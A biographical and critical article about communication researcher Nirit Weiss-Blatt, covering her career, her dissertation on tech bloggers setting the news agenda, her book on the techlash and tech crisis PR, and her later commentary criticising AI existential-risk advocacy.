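# Nirit Weiss-Blatt: communication researcher and critic of technology media

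## Her career, from public relations to AI commentary

Nirit Weiss-Blatt is a communication researcher and writer who studies how journalists and public relations people shape technology news. Her book, *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication* (2021), is about the techlash, the turn of press and public opinion against large technology companies in the second half of the 2010s. Since 2023 she has written mostly about existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity. She thinks public fear of that outcome goes far beyond the evidence, and she argues that a small circle of donors pays for much of it. She says these donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, cited her research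 in a post on X to argue that propaganda money had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025) reported the episode for *Fortune* in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* and described Weiss-Blatt as a "tech-culture scholar".

Roytburg recounts that the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded effective altruism, and that some of its members came to believe that preventing pandemics, nuclear war or rogue AI should take priority over nearer causes. The EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, defines existential risk as any risk that threatens "the destruction of the long-term potential of life", which is broad enough to cover all three.

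Before she took up that subject, Weiss-Blatt worked in public relations, in a newsroom and in universities. The CV on her blog is the fullest record of those years and the only record of several positions. The University of Haifa and the University of Southern California (USC) published shorter notices about her degrees and the start of her stay in Los Angeles.

### Public relations, journalism and a doctorate

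Weiss-Blatt dates her public relations work to 2005–2009. Her accounts included telecoms, consumer electronics, drugs and medical devices, nonprofit groups and technology regulation, the last for bodies such as the Israel Internet Association. She launched products, dealt with reporters and helped to run biomedical conferences that drew more than 6,000 people from over 45 countries. She also did crisis communication, which is what an organisation publicly says and does to limit the damage of a scandal or failure. A decade later she wrote her book about it. The dates and the list of accounts come from her alone, but USC later confirmed the outline, describing her as a former public relations professional for international technology companies.

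She started her career while she was still a student. She took a BA in communication, magna cum laude, at the Academic College of Emek Yezreel in northern Israel (2003–2006), then an MA in political science at Tel Aviv University, in a programme on political communication for executives. Her page on the University of Haifa communication department's site, *Dr. Nirit Weiss-Blatt*, lists both institutions; the years are from her CV. Her MA thesis, which she finished in 2010, examined how the public used the website of SHIL, Israel's citizens advice bureau. Sheizaf Rafaeli, who taught at Haifa's Faculty of Management, supervised the thesis and later her doctorate.

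In 2010 she moved from public relations to technology reporting. She covered Israeli start-ups and conferences, interviewed executives, and later edited news and opinion pieces by freelancers, entrepreneurs and academics. The University of Haifa identifies her outlet as TelecomNews, a Hebrew-language portal for telecoms, computing and technology, and lists her as its deputy editor from 2013. Her CV lists her work in journalism as running from 2010 to August 2017. It is less clear where she worked for the first three years, because the earliest TelecomNews article on the Haifa page dates from February 2013 and the two pieces from 2010 appeared elsewhere.

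She worked on her doctorate at Haifa alongside the newsroom job from 2011 to March 2016, supervised by Rafaeli and the communication scholar Gabriel Weimann. In her dissertation, *Agenda-Setting, Two-Step Flow and Tech Blogs*, she studied the part technology bloggers play in passing information on to the press and the public. She also wrote about blogging for TelecomNews, covering the closure of the technology blog GigaOm and the lack of "influential" bloggers in Israel. During the same years she was a research associate at the university's Center for Internet Research and wrote a journal article with Weimann and three other colleagues on whether mass communication was coming to an end. In November 2013 she won a prize for the novelty of her presentation or ideas at a colloquium of early-career researchers in Berlin.

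She taught intermittently, assisting on a course at Ariel University in 2010 and on Rafaeli's course for Haifa's MBA students in 2011. From August 2014 to June 2015 she gave guest lectures at the international school of the Technion, Israel's institute of technology in Haifa, and helped students prepare pitches for investors. She returned between October 2016 and February 2017 to teach her own course, "Innovation Journalism". By her account she proposed it, wrote the syllabus and gave every lecture, and the students' final projects were a start-up pitch and a media pitch. The course thus covered how to win media coverage as well as how technology reporters work. She had earlier given advice on pitching to journalists in a TelecomNews article of January 2015. Her own account is the only source for the Technion posts, though nothing in the other records conflicts with it.

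### The fellowship at USC

In August 2017 she became a visiting research fellow at USC's Annenberg School for Communication and Journalism. A visiting fellow joins a university for a limited time to pursue her own research, usually hosted by one or more professors, and often does some teaching. University of Haifa's *Haifa graduate Dr. Nirit Weiss-Blatt will be a post-doc fellow at USC* gives her title as Visiting International Research Fellow and describes the stay as a post-doc, a period of research that many academics do after a doctorate. Two Europeans, Laura Basu and Nadine Strauß, held the same title in the same programme.

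That programme, Media, Economics and Entrepreneurship (M{2e}), studies how economic forces change the business of journalism and communication. Her hosts were Gabriel Kahn, a professor of professional practice of journalism, and Christopher H. Smith, a clinical professor of communication. According to USC Annenberg's *M{2e} hosts visiting research fellow Dr. Nirit Weiss-Blatt* (2018), she planned to continue her Haifa research into who decides what technology news is about, and to extend it to the marketing pressure on technology journalists. She and Burghardt Tenderich, associate director of the school's Center for Public Relations, would try to establish how much companies' own communication work affects the coverage they get.

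Her work soon turned to the second question. According to her CV, she spent only the first year in M{2e} and the next two in the Center for Public Relations, where her host was Fred Cook, the center's director and the chairman of the public relations agency Golin. The talks listed on her blog show the same shift. In the autumn of 2017, Weiss-Blatt was lecturing at Annenberg under the title "Who Sets the Agenda in Tech News?". By April 2018 she was telling a class on crisis management that 2017 had been the turning point for the leading technology companies. That November she spoke on "The Reboot of Tech PR" at the launch of the center's *Relevance Report*, and in 2019 she presented a conference paper in Portland on how the techlash had changed both technology news and technology PR. The book thus grew out of her stay at the center, and Cook later wrote one of its endorsements.

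Early in 2018, USC Annenberg announced that Weiss-Blatt would teach "Promoting Innovation in Tech News" that autumn to graduate students of strategic public relations and to entrepreneurship students at the university's business school. Her CV instead lists her as the 2018 instructor of "Direct Research: Tech PR", a research group in the master's programme in strategic public relations that studied how the big technology companies responded to their scandals. The school may have renamed the original course or replaced it with this one. She also gave five guest lectures in public relations courses between October 2017 and April 2018.

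The sources differ more over how long she stayed. USC announced her as visiting scholar "for the 2017–19 academic years", which would end in the summer of 2019, while she gives the dates as August 2017 to August 2020. The most likely explanation is that the school extended her appointment after publishing its notice in February 2018. Her later activities fit a third year. Weiss-Blatt (2019) published a commentary on the techlash on the Annenberg website on 26 November 2019, and she spoke to one of the school's research groups that December. In May 2020, she presented "Tech Companies' Responses to the Evolving Techlash", a paper she wrote with Tenderich and K. Swarthout, at an online meeting of the International Communication Association.

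None of this proves that she still held the post, because former fellows also publish and give talks. The end date comes from her CV.

Readers could easily mistake Weiss-Blatt for a member of USC's faculty, and some may have. The title page of her 2021 book, *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication*, gives her affiliation as "University of Southern California, Los Angeles". This probably records where she wrote it, since she dates her work on the book from March 2020 and says her fellowship ran until that August. Emerald Publishing's page for the book calls her a former research fellow. But a *Forbes* passage reproduced on her author site refers to "the University of Southern California's Nirit Weiss-Blatt", and Family and Media's review of the book describes her as a current USC researcher. She uses "former" on both her CV and her author site, and her CV lists no university post after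 August 2020.

### Techdirt, @DrTechlash and AI Panic

The book brought her a wider audience. In April 2021 she discussed it on a podcast from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. The episode page, ITIF's *How Pack Journalism and Predictable Crisis PR Responses Have Influenced the Techlash* (2021), already describes her as a former fellow. The same month she began writing for Techdirt, a technology news and opinion site. She has also written for *Newsweek*, The Daily Beast, Tech Policy Press, Big Think and Freethink.

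On social media she uses the handle @DrTechlash, which combines her doctorate with the subject of her book. Her Techdirt articles from 2022 and 2023 end with the handle and the book's title. The closing line is longer in Weiss-Blatt (2026), *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, a film review. It identifies her as "Dr. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, Ph.D. (@DrTechlash)", a communication researcher and author of the book and the newsletter "AI Panic".

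Her most widely repeated remark under that name was a joke that drew on her Hebrew rather than her research. On 28 October 2021, when Facebook announced that it would rename the company Meta, she posted on Twitter, "In Hebrew, *Meta* means *Dead*". The London Economic quoted her as adding that "the Jewish community will ridicule this name for years to come". The new name sounds like the feminine form of the Hebrew word for "dead". Many other Hebrew speakers made the same joke, some with the hashtag #FacebookDead, and the Israeli emergency volunteers of Zaka told their followers that they were "on it". Haq included Weiss-Blatt's post in a CNN story, *Hebrew speakers mock Facebook’s corporate rebrand to Meta*, and identified her by her book. Stations elsewhere, including Canada's CTV News, ran the story. Weiss-Blatt also lists the BBC, *The Guardian*, *USA Today* and the *Jerusalem Post* among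 the outlets that reported her comment.

Her first Techdirt article on AI appeared on 22 November 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She had trained an image generator on photographs of herself, and she wrote about the pleasures and dangers of such tools. In the first months of 2023 she lectured to Israeli educators on media coverage of generative AI. The posts around *7 Ways AI Media Coverage is Failing Us* (Weiss-Blatt, 2023) show that by that spring her main target had become the people warning of extinction. She started AI Panic, a free Substack newsletter, in September 2023. The directory Reletter lists it as a weekly but counts only 27 issues in about three years, which is closer to one a month. She says it has had "hundreds of thousands of views".

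She calls the newsletter "investigative journalism" on her CV and author site. Her contributor pages at Freethink and Tech Policy Press instead describe her as a researcher, author and specialist in technology media. Both labels have some basis. She has a doctorate and peer-reviewed publications, and in December 2025, while writing about a missing activist who had threatened OpenAI staff, she found a press release showing that he was due at a press conference before his trial on the morning he disappeared. But "researcher" now describes her training and her subject, since she names no current research post, and no outside editor has to approve the investigations she publishes on Substack.

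As of May 2026, her CV listed no new position or second book. She was still writing for Techdirt that spring, and new issues of AI Panic were still coming out.

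## Her research on who sets the technology news agenda

### One product launch, three theories

In her doctoral research at Haifa, Weiss-Blatt tried to test together, on technology news, communication researchers' theories about how a story moves from blogs to newspapers and then to readers' web searches. Pew Research Center's *Bloggers Speculate on Google Innovations* (2012) describes a story that could have spread this way. In the week of 16 April 2012, bloggers wrote more about Google than about any other subject, mostly about Google Drive, a file-storage service the company was about to release. It was the seventh week out of sixteen that year in which Google had ranked among bloggers' top five stories. Newspapers might have taken up the Google Drive story a day later, and their readers might then have typed the name into a search engine.

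Agenda-setting is the theory that news media influence which issues people think are important by how much they cover them. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw first tested it on the 1968 US presidential election. In their 1972 paper, they argued that readers judge an issue's importance from how much a news outlet reports about it and where it places the story. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) reviewed scores of studies in *Agenda-Setting Research*. They called the evidence mixed, but the public generally ranked highly the issues that the media ranked highly, and the media's ranking often seemed to be the cause. The pattern was strongest for issues that most people do not experience directly, such as foreign policy.

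Intermedia agenda-setting occurs when one news outlet's choice of subjects influences another's, as when newspapers follow the blog. Journalists watch each other partly to find out what counts as news. Weaver and colleagues noted that far fewer researchers had studied where the media's agenda comes from than how it affects the public.

A third theory covers the blogger's role. In 1955 Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld proposed the two-step flow, in which media messages reach most people through better-informed "opinion leaders". Gabriel Weimann, later one of Weiss-Blatt's supervisors, combined this idea with agenda-setting. In *Who sets the agenda?*, Brosius and Weimann (1996) compared German television news from the early 1990s with 28 surveys of more than 1,000 people each. They found a group of "early recognizers" who spotted emerging issues in the media, spread them among the public, and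 also affected what the media covered. Of the four possible routes they allowed for, the one that fits the Google Drive example runs from the opinion leader to the media and then to the public.

### Whether the old theories survived the internet

All three theories are older than blogs. In 2001 Steven Chaffee and Miriam Metzger predicted that agenda-setting researchers would soon have to study which issues people tell the media to think about, instead of which issues the media tell people to think about. Weimann, Weiss-Blatt and colleagues (2014), in *Reevaluating "The End of Mass Communication?"*, checked such predictions against more than 450 later studies. They looked at media audiences, agenda-setting and the digital divide (the gap between those who can use new technology and those who cannot).

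They found that the digital divide had moved from access to use. About 80% of American adults were online by then, up from roughly 30% fifteen years earlier, but college graduates were still 1.5 times as likely as high school graduates to write a blog. Audiences had gained some power as producers of content, although large media companies and advertisers kept much of theirs. The team concluded that "old communication theories never die; they just readjust". They based this judgement on the dominant trends in the literature and did not pool the results statistically. They also treated all new media as one category, which makes it hard to tell whether a finding about Twitter holds for blogs.

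Earlier researchers had disagreed about blogs. Some found that blogs and traditional media covered different subjects, some that blogs had almost no influence on traditional media, and others that blogs had some influence. In an interview that the team quoted, McCombs said that influence mostly ran from the media to blogs and that the striking cases of the reverse were exceptions.

The University of Haifa also lists two user studies of SHIL, the advice site Weiss-Blatt examined in her MA thesis. She wrote the studies, from 2010 and 2014, with Sheizaf Rafaeli and others.

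### The dissertation on technology bloggers

Weiss-Blatt expected technology to be one of the exceptions, because reporting on it takes expertise that many bloggers had and many general reporters lacked. Vaast, Davidson and Mattson (2013) define tech bloggers as people who publish news, opinions, reviews and advice about technology online. Her dissertation asked whether traditional media still chose the subjects of technology news or the flow of information began with the bloggers. *קביעת סדר היום, הזרימה הדו-שלבית והבלוגים הטכנולוגיים* ("Agenda-setting, two-step flow and technology blogs"; Weiss-Blatt, 2017), her Hebrew summary of the dissertation for an Israeli communication journal, sets out the method and the main figures.

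She collected English-language coverage from all of 2012 on the websites of 50 American outlets. She divided the outlets into traditional media (newspapers, television and magazines) and bloggers (independent bloggers and what she called elite newsroom blogs), so her "bloggers" included professional journalists. These five types, plus a combined total for each side, made seven groups. To find the technology stories, she drew up 347 keywords for companies, products, topics, conferences and well-known executives, and ran about 2,500 searches in a commercial media database.

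The searches returned 1.5 million records, which probably overstates the number of separate articles and posts. Searching 347 keywords in seven groups takes 2,429 queries, close to the number she reported, which suggests she ran each keyword once per group. A newspaper story about Apple's iPhone would then appear under both "Apple" and "iPhone", and again in the total for traditional media.

She first ranked the keywords by the number of items about each in blogs and in traditional media, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The rankings were strongly correlated, most of all for products, and Apple, Google and Facebook were the most covered companies in both. But similar rankings do not show who chose the subjects first.

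For that she used the Granger test, a method from economics for comparing two series of figures over time. The analyst first forecasts coverage in traditional media from its own past, and then adds the past coverage in blogs to see whether the forecast improves. With a single earlier period, the second forecast looks like this:

traditional coverage now = a + b × (earlier traditional coverage) + c × (earlier blog coverage) + error

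If *c* differs from zero by more than chance would explain, blogs "Granger-cause" traditional coverage. The analyst then swaps the two series and repeats the test. Weiss-Blatt found that earlier blog coverage improved the forecast of traditional coverage (F = 2.99 to 5.78, p < 0.05), where a higher F means a larger improvement relative to the remaining error. The result in the other direction was not statistically significant. She concluded that traditional media follow the blogs in this field "and not vice versa". This is a little stronger than the test supports, because a non-significant result can also mean that an influence was too weak or irregular to detect.

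She next asked whether ideas spread in groups. Researchers call this the third level of agenda-setting. The first level concerns which subjects the media make prominent, the second which features of a subject they stress, and the third which subjects they connect. For example, a headline that mentions Google Drive and its rival Dropbox links the two in a reader's mind. Weiss-Blatt (2018) wrote in a blog post that she added network analysis because of her meeting with McCombs in Austin, Texas, in May 2013, and that he later cited her findings in his introduction to a book on cultural markets.

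Weiss-Blatt counted how often two keywords appeared in the same headline and compared the resulting networks for blogs and traditional media. Their links correlated at 0.92 for companies, 0.77 for topics and 0.74 for products. To rule out chance, she used the quadratic assignment procedure, which repeatedly shuffles the labels of one network and checks how often a random version matches the other as well as the original did. Traditional media normally ranked products differently from blogs, but in headlines containing the word "rumour" their ranking changed to match that of the blogs.

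Her 2015 chapter, "Role of tech bloggers in the flow of information", belongs to this part of the project. It appeared in *The Power of Information Networks*, a collection on third-level effects that McCombs edited with Lei Guo, whose method Weiss-Blatt had borrowed. The chapter uses technology coverage as a case study in opinion leadership. Many bloggers wanted to be opinion leaders, and some journalists already considered them so. Weiss-Blatt wanted to see whether the coverage supported that view. She compared the networks of subjects in two kinds of media, whereas Guo's earlier research had compared the media's network with the public's.

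She also interviewed leading American tech bloggers about why they came first. They mentioned the speed and number of their posts, their freedom to specialise and their interest in early-stage start-ups. Another explanation was that newspapers like to attribute a rumour to "a tech blog" to protect their own reputations if it proves false.

To measure public interest, she used Google Trends, which shows how the popularity of a search term changes over time. She followed 104 terms for the year. Searches peaked after coverage had increased, and the peaks were clearer in news searches. She attributed this to most people lacking technical knowledge and relying on experts to tell them what is worth their interest. The agenda therefore moved from bloggers to traditional media to the public, as in the Google Drive example.

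### Order in time and cause

The press release for the dissertation claimed more than the statistics supported. Newswise's *New research confirms tech blogs set the agenda for the traditional media* says that coverage in the blogs "caused" coverage in the traditional media, but two sentences later the wording is "preceded and is a strong predictor". Weiss-Blatt (2016) published the same text under her own byline in TelecomNews. Only the weaker wording is right, because the Granger causality test establishes only that one series helps to predict another. A third factor may drive both, as when rain increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams.

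The choice of time lag matters too, because trying many lags and keeping the best one makes it easier to find a lead by luck. Weimann and colleagues had listed causality and lag among the unsolved problems of agenda-setting research, and they quoted an earlier scholar's remark that researchers test lags "until the optimal one is found". Weiss-Blatt does not state in her 2017 article how many lags she tried, or whether she counted coverage by the day or the week. The unit could matter because stories move fast online. CBS News reported on a study of phrases in general web news, which found that only 3.5% travelled from blogs to the mainstream. Mainstream sites usually came first and blogs followed about two and a half hours later, a gap too short to show up in daily figures.

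That study makes her result hard to extend beyond technology, but it does not refute it, since technology news may well differ from general news, as she had argued from the start.

Counting how often traditional media cited blogs would have brought Weiss-Blatt closer to showing cause. Messner and Garrison (2011), in *Study shows some blogs affect traditional news media agenda*, did this for politics over two months and found that leading traditional media often cited blogs, though in vague terms. A citation is direct evidence that a reporter had seen the blog, but vague attribution makes the count too low, and the count misses reporters who take ideas without credit. Weiss-Blatt's interviews also suggest that blogs influenced traditional media, but she interviewed the bloggers, who had reason to think highly of their own influence.

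The search data also have limits. They show that people became curious at about the time of the coverage, a kind of interest that surveys can miss when they ask people to name the most important issue. But they do not show that anyone changed their mind. Someone who searches for Google Drive may want to buy storage, find out why a colleague dislikes it, or check an advertisement they saw.

### Companies as a common source

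Blogs can cover a story before newspapers do without influencing them. If Google sends a press release to both, the blogger might post the news within minutes and the newspaper might print it the next morning. The Granger test would then show the blog ahead, even if nobody at the newspaper had read the blog.

Weiss-Blatt's own results make this plausible. Most of the coverage was about new hardware and software, and the leading events included CES and E3, trade shows where companies present their products to many reporters. Censorship and privacy came near the bottom of the rankings, and layoffs, investigations and failures attracted little interest. A few large companies received most of the attention. In her 2017 article she wrote that these companies' public relations work might explain the pattern, and called for research into it. The rumours are the best evidence against this explanation,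 because companies do not put out press releases about rumours, although some companies do leak information.

Her advice to companies raises the same problem. She told USC Annenberg that companies with something to promote should turn to the "A-list tech bloggers", as "the efficient channel for the flow of innovative information". If a company does this successfully, the bloggers are passing on an agenda it helped set. They may still filter it, as she says, by ignoring most of what they receive. But a study that starts with the blog post cannot separate the blogger's judgement from the company's pitch.

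Her USC project with Burghardt Tenderich was meant to examine an earlier step, companies' influence over their own coverage, though her work there soon turned to company scandals. One way to measure that influence would be to add the dates and subjects of company announcements to the forecast as a third series. If earlier blog coverage then stopped improving the forecast, the announcements would more likely explain the bloggers' lead. If it still helped, the evidence for the bloggers' influence would be stronger. Researchers would also need to account for private briefings and leaks, which leave fewer records. In work that appears in *The Internet and public policy* (2021), researchers interviewed British technology journalists and editors and found that relationships with the industry influence how reporters work, but interviews cannot measure the size of the effect.

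## Her book on the techlash and how companies answered it

In *Donald Trump Caused The Techlash* (Techdirt, 2021), an article about her book's findings, Weiss-Blatt recalled that in October 2016 she proposed to USC a study of uncritical technology coverage and corporate PR. But the news she went on to analyse was from 2017, a year full of scandals, so she studied the backlash instead.

Some of the work took place in the "Tech PR" research group she taught at USC in 2018. In the book's acknowledgements, Weiss-Blatt says she started the group with Burghardt Tenderich, whom she credits with helping to shape the research there. One master's student, Katrina Swarthout, worked as her research assistant. Emerald published *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication* in March 2021 and a paperback a year later.

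### Three questions and the evidence for each

The book examines when and why coverage of technology companies turned negative, how the companies responded, and how power shifted between them and the reporters who cover them.

For the first question, Weiss-Blatt collected 253,462 articles and blog posts from American sites using Media Cloud, a tool from MIT and Harvard for searching news archives. She plotted how much coverage each company received over the year, then looked for the story behind each peak. Her charts for 2017 cover Apple, Uber, Facebook and Google, and her methods appendix also names Amazon, Microsoft, Samsung and Twitter. She compared the results with 2012, the year she had studied for her dissertation.

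To study the companies' responses, she collected 130 press releases, posts and spokespeople's statements and grouped their sentences by theme. She also interviewed 18 people, mainly to answer the third question. Thirteen were technology journalists from outlets such as the *New York Times*, Reuters, *Wired* and BuzzFeed News, and five worked in public relations. She asked them all the same core questions.

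### From product launches to scandals

In 2012 the biggest stories were about products and business. Weiss-Blatt found four peaks in coverage of Apple that year, all from launches or its developers' conference. Google's largest peak came from the conference where it showed a new tablet and its Glass spectacles, and Facebook's came from the day it first sold shares to the public. She calls this "product journalism". She told the Business Bookshelf podcast that even the suicides at Foxconn, Apple's manufacturing contractor, made such a small peak that she had to search her chart for them.

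In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published an account of sexual harassment and discrimination at the company. In March it emerged that Uber had used software called Greyball to show a fake version of its app to officials in places where it was operating illegally. In April critics alleged that Uber secretly tracked which of its drivers also worked for its rival Lyft. Uber dismissed more than 20 employees in June after an investigation into its workplace, and investors then forced out its chief executive, Travis Kalanick. Weiss-Blatt sorted the year's main scandals across all the companies into Russian election interference, false news and extremist content, privacy and data security, and harassment and discrimination.

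Apple was the exception, as its peaks in coverage in 2017 still came from products such as the iPhone X. This matters for her argument because if the press had simply turned against large technology companies that year, its coverage of Apple should have changed too. How reporters treated each company probably depended a lot on what that company had done.

### Trump, Cambridge Analytica and the question of cause

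Weiss-Blatt begins her explanation with Donald Trump's victory in November 2016, after which reporters asked whether social media had helped him win. Several of her interviewees named as their moment of reckoning a BuzzFeed article by Craig Silverman, which showed that the top false election stories on Facebook drew more shares, reactions and comments in the last months of the campaign than the top stories from 19 major news outlets. Revelations about Russian interference followed, and on 1 November 2017 Facebook, Google and Twitter testified before Congress.

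She also attributes the backlash to the companies' size, which made people distrust their power, and to unrelated scandals that piled up until critics had had enough. But in her Techdirt article she argues that the backlash might have been much smaller if Hillary Clinton had won.

Reporters also had older grievances. Stephen Jones, a public relations executive and former technology journalist, told Weiss-Blatt that reporters who criticized a company could lose access to it. In *Understanding the Techlash era*, a 2022 Emerald Publishing podcast, she described the new coverage as a "revolt" by journalists tired of secrecy and tight control. Her answer to the question about power is mostly that companies had given access in return for friendly coverage, and that fewer reporters accepted this arrangement after 2016.

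Will Rinehart described her argument differently in The Dispatch's *The Cambridge Analytica Scandal, Six Years Later* (2024). He wrote that she laid the techlash "at the feet of Cambridge Analytica", a political consultancy that used Facebook data taken from tens of millions of people and worked for Trump's campaign. That cannot be an accurate summary of her view, because Weiss-Blatt places the turn in coverage in 2017, and the scandal arguably began with newspaper reports on 17 March 2018, according to Hendrix (2023) in *The Cambridge Analytica Scandal, Five Years On*. Her introduction lists Cambridge Analytica as part of the aftermath of Trump's victory. In her account, then, the election set off the backlash and Cambridge Analytica made it bigger. However, she quotes Rinehart's line on her author site without correcting it.

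Outside research supports giving the later scandal a large part in the techlash. *Techlash or tech change* (2024), a study of Danish coverage of Mark Zuckerberg and Facebook, found that the public's view of them and of the technology industry changed dramatically.

The coverage data cannot establish that Trump's election caused the turn in coverage. A peak shows that many outlets wrote about a company at the same time, but either a run of large scandals or a change in reporters' attitudes would produce one. To separate the two, a researcher would need to compare coverage of similar scandals from before and after the election. Weiss-Blatt's closest example is Foxconn, where she can only guess that the suicides would get more coverage today. She also charts 2012 and 2017 but not the years between, so the turn could have started well before the election. A reader commenting on her Techdirt article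 made much the same objection, arguing that Trump worsened a backlash that had already begun over Amazon's effect on shops, leaks of personal data and anti-vaccine posts on Facebook.

The case that Trump's election caused the techlash therefore rests mostly on the interviews. All the interviewees traced the techlash to the election in one way or another, even though it was not the story they wrote about most. They know their own motives better than anyone could infer from a chart. But they were looking back, and some were journalists, whom Weiss-Blatt accuses of thinking as a pack, so their agreement could partly reflect a story they had come to share. There is better support for the explanation that scandals piled up, because the pile-up appears in the coverage itself and most of Uber's troubles had nothing to do with how Trump won.

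### The companies' playbook

Weiss-Blatt found that different companies responded to different scandals in very similar ways. She calls this pattern the "Tech PR Template for Crises" and takes most of the names for its parts from earlier research on how organisations repair their reputations.

| Strategy | What the company does | Typical message, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Points to its past good work | We have strict policies and a good record |
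| Excuse | Stresses its intentions | We built this to do good |
| Victimage | Presents itself as harmed by the crisis | We are victims too |
| Scapegoating | Blames someone else | Bad actors misused our platform |
| Pseudo-apology | Says sorry while playing down its responsibility | We apologise, and we need to do better |
| Corrective action | Lists repairs and promises more | We are fixing this, but our work will never be done |

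She calls the combination of reminders, excuses, victimage and scapegoating "victim–villain framing". She considers the apologies false because companies combined them with this framing, which put the blame elsewhere.

Apple's "Batterygate" shows how a response unfolds. In December 2017, critics accused the company of deliberately slowing down older iPhones as it launched new ones. Apple replied that the slowdown was meant to compensate for ageing batteries, which Weiss-Blatt classes as an excuse because it appeals to good intentions. Apple then took corrective action by cutting the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29, and customers eventually replaced more than 11 million batteries. Weiss-Blatt recounts that the scandal still led to more than 60 lawsuits, which became a single class action that Apple settled for $500 million.

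Only part of the template applies to Apple, because it had no malicious outsider to blame. Victim–villain framing suits scandals in which somebody misused a platform, such as Russian election interference, better than scandals about a company's own engineering.

Weiss-Blatt argues that the responses backfired. Critics told companies to stop playing the victim, and one journalist suggested that Facebook hire a "chief apology officer". In *Surviving the Techlash*, Weiss-Blatt (2019) made the same joke and told companies to stop blaming algorithms their own staff had built. She wanted them to focus more on thorough repairs and to work with governments and academics. Some of her advice in the previous year's edition of the same USC report was closer to the template. She had recommended that spokespeople say "we can't fix this alone", which also spreads the responsibility.

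Her reading of the phrase "our work will never be done" is also open to question. She told Emerald Publishing that it was Big Tech's "ultimate confession" that its problems were too big to fix. A year earlier, on the podcast of the think tank ITIF, its president, Rob Atkinson, had objected that any industry whose products keep changing will keep meeting new problems. She largely agreed, saying that bad actors adapt to each safeguard and that companies "have to say that". Atkinson's explanation is simpler, at least for content moderation, where people keep looking for ways around the rules.

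It is also unclear how much of the template is specific to technology. All 130 statements came from technology companies, and Weiss-Blatt herself calls the promise of corrective action "Crisis Communication 101". An airline or a bank might apologise similarly. To show that technology companies have their own template, she would need to compare their statements with a similar set from another industry.

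### Pack journalism and whether the criticism was fair

She thinks reporters were repetitive too. She uses the term "pack journalism" for journalists watching what the *New York Times* and other prestigious outlets cover, then reporting the same story from the same angle. This is close to intermedia agenda-setting, which she studied in her doctoral research, but she objects to the shared angle as much as the shared subject. She told ITIF that once enough outlets have copied one another, the coverage can grow into a media storm and other ways of telling the story disappear.

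Her interviewees admitted that the pack exists but did not think it was wrong. They said that where there is smoke there is often fire, and that companies work harder to prevent harm because journalists criticised them for not doing so.

Atkinson, whose organisation campaigns against the techlash, offered facial recognition as a counterexample. He said a US government agency had tested about a hundred systems and found around ten with no racial or gender bias, yet almost every story reported only that the algorithms were biased. Weiss-Blatt answered that if the media have a bias, it is towards conflict. By Atkinson's figures, about 90 of the systems were biased, so the headlines were correct about most of them but left out the useful fact that better ones existed.

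Many reporters may write similar stories about a congressional hearing because each thinks it important, not because they are copying one another. Showing pack journalism would require comparing the timing and wording of the stories, the kind of comparison Weiss-Blatt had tried with blogs and newspapers in her dissertation.

Whether the companies deserved the harsher coverage depends on the story. Reports on Cambridge Analytica correctly said that an academic's app had collected Facebook data against the platform's rules, which gave the press good grounds for alarm about privacy. The reports were much weaker on what the firm did with the data, and the alarm about mind control was poorly founded. Rinehart points out in The Dispatch that the firm's executives later conceded they had never used psychological profiles in the Trump campaign. The Nation's *What Netflix's 'Great Hack' Gets Wrong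 About Cambridge Analytica* goes further and argues that the firm could not have stolen the election even if it had tried.

Weiss-Blatt blames such exaggeration on technological determinism, the belief that technology shapes society and people's choices matter little. Her example is the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, which she thinks used scare tactics while condemning them. She worries that such overstatement makes it easier for companies to dismiss serious complaints. Her objection is weaker against the reporting on Uber, which concerned decisions by named managers.

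### Endorsements and reviews

The warmest praise for the book comes from its promotional endorsements. Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor at the City University of New York, called it an "indictment of the news industry's simplistic, binary worldview". He stressed her finding that the shift came with Trump's election and added that journalists had blamed internet companies "rather than examine their own culpability", a sharper accusation than she makes herself. Fred Cook also endorsed the book, but he had hosted her fellowship and wrote the foreword.

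An Italian marketing specialist wrote an independent review of Weiss-Blatt's book for Family and Media, an international think tank. The reviewer mostly summarises the book, accepts its account of the turn in 2017, and adds examples from Europe and Colombia because the book is about the United States. The reviewer does not test Weiss-Blatt's methods, and wrongly states that Facebook sold the data of 87 million users in the Cambridge Analytica affair.

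### Facebook stops apologising

The book's last chapter covers the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when people were briefly grateful for the technology that kept them working and in touch. Weiss-Blatt predicted that the techlash would outlast this renewed goodwill. She gained new material in the autumn of 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal documents that became known as the Facebook Files and the Facebook Papers.

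Weiss-Blatt noticed that Facebook no longer followed the template she had described. She told Emerald Publishing that the company attacked Haugen and denied the accusations instead of apologising. She wrote about the new approach in "The Emerging Tech PR Template for Attacking Whistleblowers", an article for Tech Policy Press. She also saw "Facebook fatigue" among the public, with so many revelations that people could not remember them and moved on.

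In a Techdirt article from the same autumn, she set out the dispute between the two sides. She later summarised it for Techdirt as a disagreement over whether Facebook amplifies people's behaviour or only mirrors it, whether algorithms or the people who build and use them are to blame, and whether to repair the platform or the underlying social problems.

In 2022 Weiss-Blatt directed more of her criticism at critics of the tech industry. She wrote an article for The Daily Beast titled "Don't Be So Certain Social Media Is Undermining Democracy", and in a February 2023 podcast she and its host, Lee Vinsel, discussed claims about social media's harms that do not seem to survive empirical testing. In May 2022 she published a guide on Techdirt that told technology journalists to distrust overconfident critics as much as overconfident entrepreneurs and to ask both for evidence. She objected to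 a claim in one article that Zuckerberg could decide "day by day, hour by hour" how angry people would be, because the article gave no factual explanation of how he could do this.

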